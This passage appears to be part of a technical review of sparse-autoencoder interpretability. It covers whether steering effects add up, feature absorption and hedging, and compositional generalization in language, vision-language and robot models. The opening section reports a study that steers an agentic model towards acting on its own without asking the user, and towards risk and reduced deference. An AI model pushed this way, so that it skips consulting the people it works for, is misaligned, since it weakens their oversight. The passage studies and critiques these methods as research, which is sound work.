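In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) measured each intervention's effect on several traits. The agent was Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a language model with 35 billion parameters, about three billion of them active for each token. It could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user a question.

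Yap trained nine TopK SAEs at different places in the model and wrote pairs of prompts meant to elicit more or less of five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks (which the paper calls risk calibration) and deference. For each trait, a linear probe learned to tell the two kinds of prompt apart from the SAE features. If $w_i$ is the probe's weight for feature $i$ and $u_i$ is that feature's direction, the steering vector is

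$$v=\sum_i w_i\,u_i$$

Each vector is therefore a mixture of features. For autonomy, 48 features account for half of the vector's squared length, and 315 account for 95 percent. The results can't show that any single feature has a separate role.

Yap ran 50 scenarios under each of 36 conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs. Without steering, 78 percent of the agent's tool calls were questions to the user. When Yap added twice the autonomy vector, questions fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario, and other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. The effect on other tool calls had a Cohen's $d$ of 1.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.43. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and values above 0.8 conventionally count as large.

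The next table gives $d$ for all five vectors at the same multiplier. The column headings describe what Yap counted as a sign of each trait.

| Steering vector | No questions to the user (autonomy) | Number of other tool calls (tool use) | Number of turns (persistence) | Share of calls that run code or write files (risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
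| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Every vector affected at least one other trait as much as or more than its own. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly change the same disposition, to act independently instead of asking the user. The table has no column for deference because deference is measured by whether the agent asked the user at least one question, which is the exact reverse of the measure for autonomy.

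This measure of autonomy also weakens the conclusion, because a run without questions counts as fully autonomous even if the agent does nothing. The persistence and risk vectors have the highest autonomy scores, at 1.29 each, but Yap reports that they mostly suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions. In the condition reported for the risk vector, 70 percent of scenarios contained no tool call, compared with 38 percent without steering. The two scores are therefore poor evidence of independence. Only the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors clearly increased other tool calls.

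The deference vector also had the opposite of its intended effect. When Yap added it, the agent asked fewer questions. The prompts defined deference as following instructions literally and not challenging the user. An agent can do both without asking anything, so the number of questions may measure a different trait.

The agents all asked less, but their behavior still differed between vectors. In the conditions that Yap singles out, agents under the autonomy vector ran code and searched the web about equally often, while 88 percent of the calls under the tool-use vector were searches.

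The tool-use and risk vectors give more useful evidence on whether the parts are separate. Both come from the same SAE and layer, and they are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.065. Their probes fitted the prompts almost equally well ($R^2$ of 0.792 and 0.795), but the tool-use vector increased tool calls, while the risk vector never redirected the agent towards other actions. A trait can therefore have its own readable direction that does not control the matching behaviour. The other vectors are also nearly perpendicular, but they come from different layers, so comparing their angles means little.

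Yap's preprint is the work of a single independent researcher and studies one model. Yap did not test random directions of equal length as a control, or compare the vectors with a simple difference between average activations, which would show whether the SAE contributed anything. The results pool scenarios from coding, research, communication and data analysis, and the prompts used to find the vectors came from the same four areas. Leaving one area out when fitting the probes, and reporting results for each area separately, would come closer to testing transfer.

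### Features for calling tools

The way researchers build the dictionary can also make one feature seem to control a whole ability. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) compares the language model Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call tools. The paper uses two designs of crosscoder, a type of SAE that encodes the activations of two models with one set of features. One design reserves some features for each model, while the other lets every feature serve both.

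With reserved features, strengthening a single one raised the share of correct tool names by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. Without them, strengthening two features raised it by 57.5 points, and the largest gain, 70 points, came with 33. The network was the same in both cases, so the number of features an ability seems to need depends partly on the dictionary.

The single feature also represents something narrower than "tool use". An answer counted as correct if it named any tool listed in the prompt, even one that didn't suit the request. The features that best distinguished tool use from ordinary text mostly detected the fixed template in which the model writes its calls. Such a feature can serve many tools, but the researchers tested it only on prompts in one format, all from the dataset used to train the crosscoders.

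Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tested the choice between tools using average activations instead of SAE features. They subtracted the average for one tool from the average for another and added the difference to the activation for a new request. Across eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56 to 78 percent of 210 ordered pairs. They also tested a single direction per target tool, computed by subtracting the average over all fifteen tools from the target's average. This switched 68 to 80 percent as many calls as the pairwise differences did, without using the starting tool's own average. One direction can therefore redirect requests made for quite different purposes.

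Part of what is reused is a word rather than a concept. When Wu and colleagues applied the change at the last layer, where it affects only the first token of the answer, a direction that merely favoured the target tool's name worked at least as well. On a list of real tools whose names began with their subject area, such as finance, steering never switched the call between two tools in the same area. But in the middle layers of the three models they examined most closely, the averaged directions switched more calls than directions that only favoured the name, so the averaged directions also carried some information about the choice before the model turned it into a word.

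## Whether the effects of features add up

Most of the experiments so far changed one direction at a time. An agent that recombines parts has to use several at once, so we need to know whether the effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one separately.

### Adding directions and adding effects

The SAE decoders described so far add directions by construction. *PolySAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose decoder also has terms for pairs and triples of features. One such pair, "coffee" and "star", picks out contexts about Starbucks, which neither feature identifies alone.

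Even when feature directions add exactly, their effects on behaviour may not. Suppose the features "grasp" and "soup" have strengths $f_g$ and $f_s$, and a neuron in a later layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_g+f_s-1)$. The neuron outputs 0 when one feature has strength 1 and the other has strength 0, but it outputs 1 when both have strength 1. The two separate effects therefore sum to 0, while the joint effect is 1.

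*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits a feature's contribution to the activation into two perpendicular parts, one along the direction in which activations vary most and one containing the rest. Although the parts add up exactly to the contribution, their effects on prediction loss did not add up to its effect. For 50 influential features in the language model Pythia-6.9B, removing the parts separately increased the loss by totals of 0.69 and 1.55 nats (the unit of loss), or 2.23 together, while removing the whole contributions increased it by only 1.99. In Llama-3.1-8B, the parts' combined effect was instead smaller than that of the whole, at 0.73 compared with 0.83. Some of the mismatch may come from the choice of measure, because the loss is a nonlinear function of the network's output.

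### The additivity residual

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, introduced a measure of how far effects depart from a sum. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active features at one layer and token position. They keep a subset $S$ of these features and subtract the contributions of the others from the original activation $h$:

$$\tilde h(S)=h-\sum_{i\notin S} f_i v_i$$

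This is ablation applied to several features at once. The network then finishes its computation, and the researchers record one number, $g(S)$, such as how much higher it scores the correct form of a verb than the wrong one. They repeat this for 384 random subsets, in which each feature has an even chance of staying. They use 256 of the subsets to fit a model that gives each feature one fixed effect:

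$$a(S)=\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i$$

The additivity residual is the share of the variation in behaviour that the best model of this kind leaves unexplained:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_1=\frac{\mathbb E\big[(g(S)-a(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[g(S)]}$$

Ma and colleagues estimate it on the remaining 128 subsets. If the rest of the network were linear over the activations tested, the residual would be zero.

Two features are enough to show what a given value means. Suppose the response is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one and 3 with both:

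| Features kept | Response | Best additive fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| A | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| A and B | 3 | 2.75 | 0.25 |

The interaction is the part of the joint response that the separate effects don't account for, $3-1-1+0=1$. It is as large as the effect of either feature alone, but it makes up only a small share of the variance. The average response is 1.25 and the variance is 1.1875. Every squared error of the best additive fit is 0.0625, so the residual is $0.0625/1.1875$, or about 5.3 percent of the variance.

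The fit does this by giving each feature an effect of 1.5, halfway between its effect without the other feature (1) and with it (2). Someone who measured A and B separately and added the results would predict less accurately. If they started with neither feature and added each one alone, they would predict 2 for the pair instead of 3. If they started with both, they would find that removing either one lowers the total by 2 and predict a loss of 4 for removing both, when the real loss is 3. A small residual therefore doesn't mean that we can measure features one at a time and add up the results.

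With more features, a single strong interaction is even easier to miss. If 16 features each have an average effect of 1, one pair could have an interaction of 1.8 and still leave a residual of only 5 percent, provided the other effects add up.

### Eighteen settings and a rotation control

Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours in three language models, Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The behaviours included copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact. Across the 18 combinations of behaviour and model, the median residual over 1,000 prompts ranged from 1.5 to 8.2 percent. An additive model therefore explains most of the variation, although the two-feature example would fall in the middle of that range.

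Low residuals might only mean that the rest of the network is nearly linear around these activations, in which case any set of directions would do about as well. To check, the researchers replaced the 16 contributions with mixtures of them that span the same space and have the same sum. With three contributions $a$, $b$ and $c$, one such replacement is

$$\tfrac13(-a+2b+2c),\qquad \tfrac13(2a-b+2c),\qquad \tfrac13(2a+2b-c)$$

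Keeping all three mixtures gives the original activation, but removing one of them changes it differently from removing $a$, $b$ or $c$.

The SAE features had a lower median residual than the rotated directions in all 18 settings. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the medians were 0.0218 and 0.1196. The advantage was sometimes tiny. For comparing numbers in Mistral, the medians were 0.0646 and 0.0656, and the SAE did better than its typical rotation on only 54 percent of prompts.

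This is good evidence that SAE features divide up an activation better than a random division does. Some of the gap may be because the mixtures produce odd activations. For example, keeping only the first mixture above gives the network a negative amount of $a$, which an SAE feature never has. A comparison with directions learned by another method would be a harder test for the SAE.

The size of the intervention also matters. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings. Most smooth functions are close to linear over a small enough range, so effects that add up under small changes may not add up under strong steering.

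The residual also varies with depth, and the main tests used fairly late layers. The researchers tracked three behaviours through each model. At the earliest layer they sampled, the residual was between 11 and 28 percent, and in eight of nine cases it was lower at the last sampled layer. Random rotations showed the same decline in eight of nine cases, so much of the decline probably occurs because less computation remains after a later layer. The low residuals from late layers of language models are therefore a poor guide to how the two features that Swann and colleagues steered in layer 5 of π0.5's backbone would combine.

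The number of features also matters. In a smaller Gemma model, the residual for comparing numbers rose from 4.6 percent with six features to 8.7 percent with twenty. Swann and colleagues' dictionary has 100 features active at a time.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee additive effects either. Across six SAEs trained for the same layer of that smaller model, predictions of whether a change would raise or lower the response tended to be wrong more often on prompts with a higher additivity residual. Reconstruction error had almost no relationship with these mistakes, or a slightly negative one.

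### What pairs of features add

Adding terms for pairs of features may improve on a model of single effects. Sixteen features form 120 pairs, so the number of coefficients rises from 17 to 137. Ma and colleagues measured how well each model ranked subsets it wasn't fitted to. The pair terms raised the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996, and the correlation improved in every setting. To check that the improvement didn't come just from having more coefficients, they also fitted models with 120 randomly chosen terms for triples instead of pairs. The pair models did better in all 18 settings.

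The additive models were already close to perfect at ranking, which can happen even when features interact. In the two-feature example, the additive fit gets every response wrong but still puts all four in the right order. That may be good enough for choosing which features to keep, but it is less useful for predicting how a robot will move when two features are active together.

The effects of steering were much further from additive. Ma and colleagues took 16 features that other researchers had published for steering Llama-3.1 8B, each in a different layer and with a fixed strength. They tried 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations and measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects.

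| Model of the combined effect | Variance unexplained | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 64% | 0.587 |
| Single features and pairs | 39% | 0.779 |

Here single effects leave most of the variation unexplained, and even pairs leave more than a third. This test differed from the earlier ones in several ways at once. The researchers added directions instead of removing existing contributions, and a direction added in layer 12 can alter what the network does with one added in layer 20. Accuracy also depends only on whether the right answer scores highest, so a change in the scores may have no effect until it is large enough to move the right answer into or out of first place.

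The same 16 features behaved differently across subjects. Single effects left 22 percent of the variance unexplained in engineering and 92 percent in chemistry. Adding the effects of pairs improved the ranking of combinations in chemistry from 0.32 to 0.71, but made it worse in four subjects, most of all in law, where it fell from 0.51 to 0.42. With only 100 questions per subject, a few answers can shift these figures, and a model with 137 coefficients can overfit.

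These results are the closest the study comes to comparing tasks, but they don't test whether a feature has the same effect in each task. The researchers fitted a separate set of effects for each subject and, in the ablation tests, for each prompt. A feature could therefore raise the score of the right answer in one prompt and lower it in another, even if both prompts had a residual of zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) treats the consistency of a feature's effects as a separate question and cites earlier findings that steering sometimes has the opposite of its intended effect.

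### When an adjective removes the features of a noun

The additivity residual starts from features that are already active. We can also ask whether combining inputs combines their active features. If a model represents "yellow shovel" as a shovel that is yellow, the features for "shovel" should stay active when we add "yellow".

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns and short sentences of the form "This is a shovel". They added up to five compatible adjectives, one at a time, and always compared the features active at the noun. If $F_0$ is the set of features active in the plain sentence and $F_k$ the set after $k$ adjectives, the lost-feature rate is

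$$R_k=\frac{|F_0\setminus F_k|}{|F_0|}$$

The rate was typically between 20 and 60 percent in the models examined, which had 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It rose with the number of adjectives and was usually higher in deeper layers, where a single adjective switched off about half of the noun's features.

A TopK SAE can't pass this test because it activates a fixed number of features at every token, so it can't add new ones without losing others. Suppose it keeps 100, and "yellow" brings in five new features at the noun. Five of the old ones, or 5 percent, then have to switch off, even if the network still represents everything it did about the shovel. Swann and colleagues also used TopK, so disappearing features in their dictionaries would be weak evidence about π0.5. Most of Bolik and colleagues' dictionaries don't fix the number of features at each token, so this limit can't explain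 their results as a whole.

SAEs without the limit can pass in principle. Bolik and colleagues built artificial activations by adding known, nearly perpendicular directions, and trained ReLU SAEs on them. They compared the features active when two directions were added with the features active for each direction alone. In the small version of the experiment, the overlap was typically between 0.8 and 1, where 1 means the combined set is exactly the union of the two separate sets. In the larger versions, SAEs with far fewer features did worse. An SAE with enough features can therefore preserve parts when the activation is a sum of them.

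Two familiar explanations account for only some of the losses in real text. The first is that a narrow feature, such as one for yellow shovels, activates in place of a general one. But the losses followed much the same pattern in Gemma dictionaries trained to discourage this as in other kinds. The second is that feature directions overlap, as in the earlier example where closing the gripper hid the soup. Adding random feature directions to the activations caused losses of a similar size in some layers, but the pattern across layers didn't match the one for real adjectives.

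A model can also lose a feature without losing the information. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, about 60 percent of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. Their encoder outputs at the noun had mostly fallen to near zero instead of becoming strongly negative. In Mistral-7B, by contrast, almost all of the lost features that had been active earlier had negative outputs. The rate also counts the loss of a weak feature the same as the loss of a strong one.

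Some of the lost features may have had little to do with shovels. The noun comes straight after "a" in the plain sentence but after an adjective in the longer one, so a feature for a noun that directly follows an article would disappear whichever adjective was added. This would fit the finding that the first adjective usually causes the largest loss and later ones cause less. Putting a meaningless word before the noun would help separate the effect of grammar and position from that of meaning.

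### Countries and relations that combine

Groups of features can be more stable than single ones. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for groups in Gemma 2 2B that represent a country, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital city of". They built them as follows:

1. They run a prompt such as "The capital city of China is" and record the five most active features at each token in every layer.
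2. They link two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
3. They discard features that fire on more than 1 percent of ordinary text, and treat each connected group that remains as a candidate.
4. They ablate each candidate and keep those that change the model's answer in a meaningful way. For example, ablating a country group makes the model name other countries' capitals.
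5. For each country they keep only the features that recur across all three relations, and for each relation only those that recur across all ten countries.

The last step matters because it removes features specific to a single combination, such as "China's capital". The resulting modules span several layers. Most country modules begin in the first layer, and the relation modules are in the second half of the network.

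Deng and colleagues then ask for China's capital in a prompt with a different format. If they ablate the China module and amplify the Nigeria module, the model answers "Abuja". If they replace the capital module with the language module, it answers "Chinese". If they make both changes, it answers "English", Nigeria's official language. They run the same kind of test on translating words and transforming verbs. The last column shows how often both changes would succeed if each succeeded independently at its average rate.

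| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both | Product of the separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% | 89% |
| Translation of 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% | 74% |
| Transformation of 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% | 11% |

The two changes seem not to interfere with each other for countries, but they interfere somewhat for translation. The average for verbs combines very different success rates. Changing both the verb and the relation worked 79 percent of the time when the target relation was "first letter" and at most 2 percent of the time for synonyms, antonyms and past tenses. In one failure, the researchers tried to turn a request for an antonym of "break" into a request to capitalise "include". The model answered "Exclude", so it had changed the verb and capitalised its answer but was still producing an antonym.

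A single feature can produce much of a module's effect. Using only the most influential feature for each country and relation, Deng and colleagues succeeded in 83 percent of attempts to change the country or the relation alone, and in 75 percent of attempts to change both. The country modules were also fairly specific, since ablating them left facts about other combinations intact. But ablating the verb modules reduced accuracy on country facts from 100 to 73 percent.

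This is the best evidence in the section for parts that a network can recombine, but Deng and colleagues selected these modules partly for that ability. They chose the modules by hand, based on how each affected the answers, and tuned the steering strength. For translation and verbs they had to merge several groups, and for verbs they used groups specific to each combination. They also held no combination out of the search. For example, prompts about Nigeria's language helped to define both the Nigeria module and the language module. Whether features can be read in held-out combinations is a separate question.

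### A failed combination in a vision-language model

Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, reports the opposite result. The main model was Qwen3-VL-8B, which answered multiple-choice questions about simple generated images. Zhou selected one set of SAE features that distinguished a type of visual question from the others and a second set that distinguished complex reasoning from plain description. The intervention multiplies the activations of a chosen set $\mathcal S$ by a factor $\lambda$ at the image patches:

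$$h'=h+\sum_{j\in\mathcal S}(\lambda-1)\,z_j\,v_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's activation. With the first set alone and $\lambda=2$, accuracy on the test questions rose by 0.37 percentage points. With both sets and $\lambda=0.5$, it fell by 1.71 points, and the share of answers that changed rose from 11.4 to 14.9 percent. Zhou concludes that the sets interfere with each other and reports similar drops for combined sets in three other models.

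The formula suggests a simpler explanation. Setting $\lambda=2$ adds each feature's contribution a second time, while $\lambda=0.5$ subtracts half of it. If the experiments followed the published formula, Zhou strengthened the single set and weakened the combined one. Zhou chose 0.5 to make the two changes about equally large, and they were, but in opposite directions. Weakening useful features should reduce accuracy even if the sets didn't interfere.

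The gain of 0.37 points from the single set is also small, about two questions in 600, and in InternVL3.5-8B the single set reduced accuracy by 1.3 points. The main comparison also leaves out the second set alone, so we can't say what the sum of the separate effects would have been. Zhou's results are therefore compatible with interference but don't demonstrate it. To test for interference, one would strengthen each set alone and then both together, for example with $\lambda=1.5$ for the combined set.

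Zhou's account of the mechanism is also unclear. In the abstract, Zhou attributes the failure to combined sets amplifying the shift in the activation, but in the theoretical argument the two sets partly cancel, which would make the shift smaller.

### How the results fit together

The country modules can recombine successfully even when the additivity residual is large. Suppose the response is 1 if the model answers "English" and 0 otherwise. Changing only the country gives "Abuja", and changing only the relation gives "Chinese", so both responses are 0, as is the response with neither change. Making both changes gives "English", so the response is 1. The interaction is then 1 and the residual is 33 percent, even though the model has combined the two parts perfectly.

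The effects might still add up in the scores the model gives each answer. If the Nigeria module added one point to both "Abuja" and "English", and the language module added one point to both "Chinese" and "English", then "English" would win with two points through addition alone. This may partly explain why Ma and colleagues found small residuals for differences in scores and large ones for accuracy. Whether effects add up therefore depends on both the features and the chosen measure, so a failure to add up doesn't prove that a network lacks reusable parts.

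The lost features in Bolik and colleagues' test are also compatible with the small residuals. Their test concerns the step from the input to the active features, and Ma and colleagues' concerns the step from the active features to the output. "Shovel" and "yellow shovel" could activate quite different features even if the effects of the active features add up almost perfectly in each case. That would be bad for reuse, because although we could predict the effect of each combination after studying it, we could apply less of what we had learned from "shovel" to "yellow shovel".

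Deng and colleagues partly avoided this problem by keeping only features that recurred across prompts. If the word "capital" switches off half of China's features and "currency" switches off a different half, the features that stay active with both words end up in the module. Stable modules can therefore exist alongside many unstable features. The success of the modules shows that a search can find parts that recombine, but it doesn't show that most of the dictionary consists of such parts.

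None of the four studies tested an agent across tasks. They measured a single answer or the features active in one sentence. In a closed-loop rollout, two effects that add up in one time step might not add up over the whole episode. OpenVLA also chooses a bin for each movement, so two features that each leave the choice unchanged could together change it. π0.5 produces continuous movements, so small effects might add up more smoothly. The two features that Swann and colleagues steered would be an interesting pair to test together, since one makes the arm hover over an object and the other sends it to the destination.

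## How training combinations get built into the dictionary

To find modules that recombine, Deng and colleagues had to discard features specific to a single combination, such as "China's capital". An SAE can learn such features even when the network stores the country and the relation separately, because merging parts often lowers the SAE's training loss.

### Why a merged feature costs less

Suppose a robot policy represents "grasp" and "soup" as perpendicular directions of length one, $u_g$ and $u_s$, and the two always occur together in the SAE's training data. The activation is then always $u_g+u_s$, and a dictionary can rebuild it exactly in two ways:

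$$u_g+u_s \;=\; 1\cdot u_g+1\cdot u_s \;=\; \sqrt2\cdot\frac{u_g+u_s}{\sqrt2}$$

The L1 penalty adds up the activations. The sum is 2 with separate features and about 1.41 with one combined feature, so training favors the combined feature however small the penalty's weight is. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but the combined feature takes up only one of the $k$ features that can be active at once, instead of two.

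Anders and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this on a tiny network that compresses four numbers, $x_1,x_2,y_1,y_2$, into two and then recovers them. Each input contained one $x$ and one $y$, as a picture might contain one colour and one shape. The network put $x_1$ and $x_2$ at opposite ends of one axis and $y_1$ and $y_2$ at opposite ends of the other. The researchers then trained SAEs on the two-dimensional activations.

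When the $x$ and $y$ parts always had equal strength, the SAEs mostly learned the pairs. Only one of the five SAEs learned any individual part. Commenters objected that equal strengths put every activation on a diagonal, so the data gave no reason to treat the axes as the true parts, and Anders accepted the criticism.

When the two strengths varied independently, so that the activations filled a square, almost all the SAEs still learned the pairs. The penalty can explain this too. For strengths $a$ and $b$, the penalty is $a+b$ with features along the axes and $\sqrt2\max(a,b)$ with features along the diagonals. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the penalty averages 1 for the axes and about 0.94 for the diagonals.

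Anders and colleagues also tried data in which three quarters of the inputs contained only an $x$ or only a $y$. More SAEs found the parts, but not reliably. For this data, the same arithmetic gives an average penalty of 0.63 for the parts and 0.77 for the pairs, so the remaining failures probably come from training that got stuck. In this model, the penalty is lower for the parts once they occur alone in more than about 22 percent of inputs.

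That threshold applies only if the dictionary can hold either the parts or the pairs, but not both. A larger dictionary can hold both and activate the pair feature whenever the pair occurs. The toy model also has as many pairs as parts, so learning the parts saves no features, unlike in the earlier example with four actions and five objects.

### A general feature with exceptions

A dictionary that holds both kinds of feature is likely to show what *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls feature absorption, which occurs when one property implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, but so do many other words. An SAE could activate both a "starts with S" feature and a "short" feature on that word. It can lower the sparsity penalty by giving the "short" feature a direction that includes both properties and leaving the "starts with S" feature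 inactive. The reconstruction stays perfect, and nothing changes for other words.

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in artificial data with four perpendicular directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then let the second direction occur only when the first did. The SAE's feature for the first direction stopped firing whenever the second direction was present, and the direction of its second feature became the sum of both directions.

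They found the same pattern in the language model Gemma 2 2B. One feature seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", but a feature for that word does. The "short" feature's direction is about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the general feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S as the answer. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

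To measure how common this is, they looked for words on which every feature for a letter was inactive but a linear probe still identified the letter. They counted a word as a case of absorption if ablating one other feature had by far the largest effect and that feature's direction was at least slightly aligned with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma, and the rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity.

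The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed property or the general feature still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, where attention has already moved the information to another token. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a later version that avoids this problem by measuring each feature's contribution to the probe directly. The measure in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also counts partial absorption.

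*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for one TopK dictionary with about 4,000 features. Its main feature for S missed 682 words and word fragments that start with S, and a single feature for "st" fired on 306 of them. But the "st" feature also fired on "estanding", which doesn't start with S. Almost all the absorbing features overlapped with the general feature in this way, and about half of their tokens started with other letters. Absorption in real dictionaries therefore doesn't need the strict hierarchy of the artificial data.

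Allowing more active features reduces absorption. As the number of active features grew in Zhang and colleagues' dictionaries, the general feature fired in 41, then 91, then 99 percent of the cases where a specific feature fired. At the highest number, however, the features had begun to respond to unrelated things.

For an agent, every combination implies its parts, as grasping soup implies grasping. A "grasp soup" feature can therefore absorb "grasp", leaving a general grasping feature that fires for every object except soup. Ablating the general feature would leave soup grasps intact, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the policy uses a separate routine for soup. MIND, the naming method of Ahmed and colleagues, requires only 5 percent recall, so it would still name the general feature "grasp".

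### When the dictionary is too small

Absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries, but smaller dictionaries also mix parts, for a different reason. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) attributes the mixing in smaller dictionaries to the reconstruction error. An SAE with too few features can often lower its squared error more by reconstructing several things imperfectly than one of them perfectly.

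Suppose one feature has to serve both "gripper closed" and "holding soup", which are perpendicular directions of length one. The robot never holds soup with the gripper open. Let $p_1$ be how often the gripper is closed without soup and $p_2$ how often it is closed on soup. If the feature points at an angle $\theta$ from "gripper closed" towards "holding soup", and the encoder uses the same direction, the average squared error is

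$$p_1\sin^2\theta+p_2\,(1-\sin2\theta),\qquad\text{which is smallest when}\quad \tan2\theta=\frac{2p_2}{p_1}$$

If the two cases are equally common, the best angle is about 32 degrees. The feature's direction is then 0.85 times "gripper closed" plus 0.53 times "holding soup". Its error is 0.19, compared with 0.5 for a feature that points exactly at "gripper closed". It would fire on every closed grip, so a researcher would probably name it "gripper closed", but steering with it would also add a substantial "holding soup" component.

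The curves in *Feature Hedging* also have their minimum between the general direction and the sum of the two. Similarly, when factors tend to exclude each other, the feature for one contains a negative amount of the other. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, because the negative component never activates an extra feature. When the SAE had as many features as true directions, it recovered those directions despite the correlation.

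No dictionary size therefore avoids both problems. Swann and colleagues' dictionaries of 2,048 features may be too small for all the concepts that π0.5 stores, which would cause hedging. Yet they are large enough to hold a separate feature for each scene in the study's 40 LIBERO tasks.

### Training on two pairs and testing on a third

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether SAEs can handle combinations of concepts held out of training. Their smallest example has three concepts, with strengths $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, represented by only two coordinates. The training data contain $z_1$ with $z_2$ and $z_2$ with $z_3$, but never $z_1$ with $z_3$. Since $z_1$ always comes with $z_2$ in training, features can mix the two and still reconstruct the training data well. These mixed features give the wrong code when $z_1$ appears with $z_3$. Even a fully supervised SAE failed to reconstruct this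 pair.

The larger experiments had between 50 and 10,000 concepts, usually with ten active at once. In training, the first concept appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list, and in the test it appeared only with those from the second half.

The researchers wanted to know whether the encoder or the dictionary was at fault. An SAE's encoder computes every code in one pass, with weights fitted to the combinations in the training data. The alternative is to solve for the code afresh each time. Given an activation $y$ and a matrix $W$ whose columns are the dictionary's directions, the algorithm FISTA finds

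$$h^*=\arg\min_h\ \tfrac12\lVert y-Wh\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

It starts with every feature's activation at zero. It then repeatedly adjusts all the activations to reduce the error and shrinks them towards zero, typically for 100 rounds or more. Because it adjusts the activations together, it can account for overlap between the features' directions.

In the earlier example with soup, bowl and closed gripper, no single-pass encoder gave the right code both for soup with a closed gripper and for soup with the bowl. Minimising this formula gives the right code for both, as long as $\lambda$ is very small and activations can't be negative.

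Barin-Pacela and colleagues scored each method by the average correlation between the true concepts and the features that best matched them, where 1 is perfect. DL-FISTA, in the last row, learns its own dictionary by alternating between solving for the codes and improving the directions.

| Dictionary | How the code is computed | Correlation with the true concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True directions (the "oracle") | FISTA | At least 0.95 |
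| Learned by an SAE | SAE encoder | About 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | FISTA | About 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by DL-FISTA | FISTA | About 0.75 to 0.95 |

The paper's conclusion gives a lower minimum for the oracle, 0.83, but either figure shows that the problem can be solved with the right directions. Replacing the encoder while keeping the SAE's dictionary hardly helped. The researchers therefore conclude that the learned directions are mainly at fault.

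TopK SAEs are an exception when there are few concepts. With 100 concepts, their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and their dictionaries scored about 0.87 on held-out combinations. But only about half the features the encoder switched on were correct, so here the encoder seems weaker than the dictionary. The advantage disappeared with more concepts. With 5,000, a TopK SAE still switched on the right number of features, but only 3 percent of them were correct.

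DL-FISTA also failed at that size, and its score fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 concepts. It did about equally badly on familiar and new combinations because it hadn't found the directions. The large experiments therefore show how hard dictionary learning is, but they provide less evidence about held-out combinations.

More training data did not fix the SAEs' low scores either. With 100 concepts, going from 100 to 1,000 training examples raised DL-FISTA's score from about 0.5 to 0.98. The scores of the ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and the JumpReLU SAE's score fell below 0.1. Recording more episodes of the same kind may therefore do little to improve a robot's dictionary.

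Barin-Pacela and colleagues then applied the methods to two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Here nobody knows the true directions, so they trained classifiers on each method's codes and measured accuracy on eight text-classification datasets:

| Model | Classifier on raw activations | Classifier on SAE codes | Classifier on DL-FISTA codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
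| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

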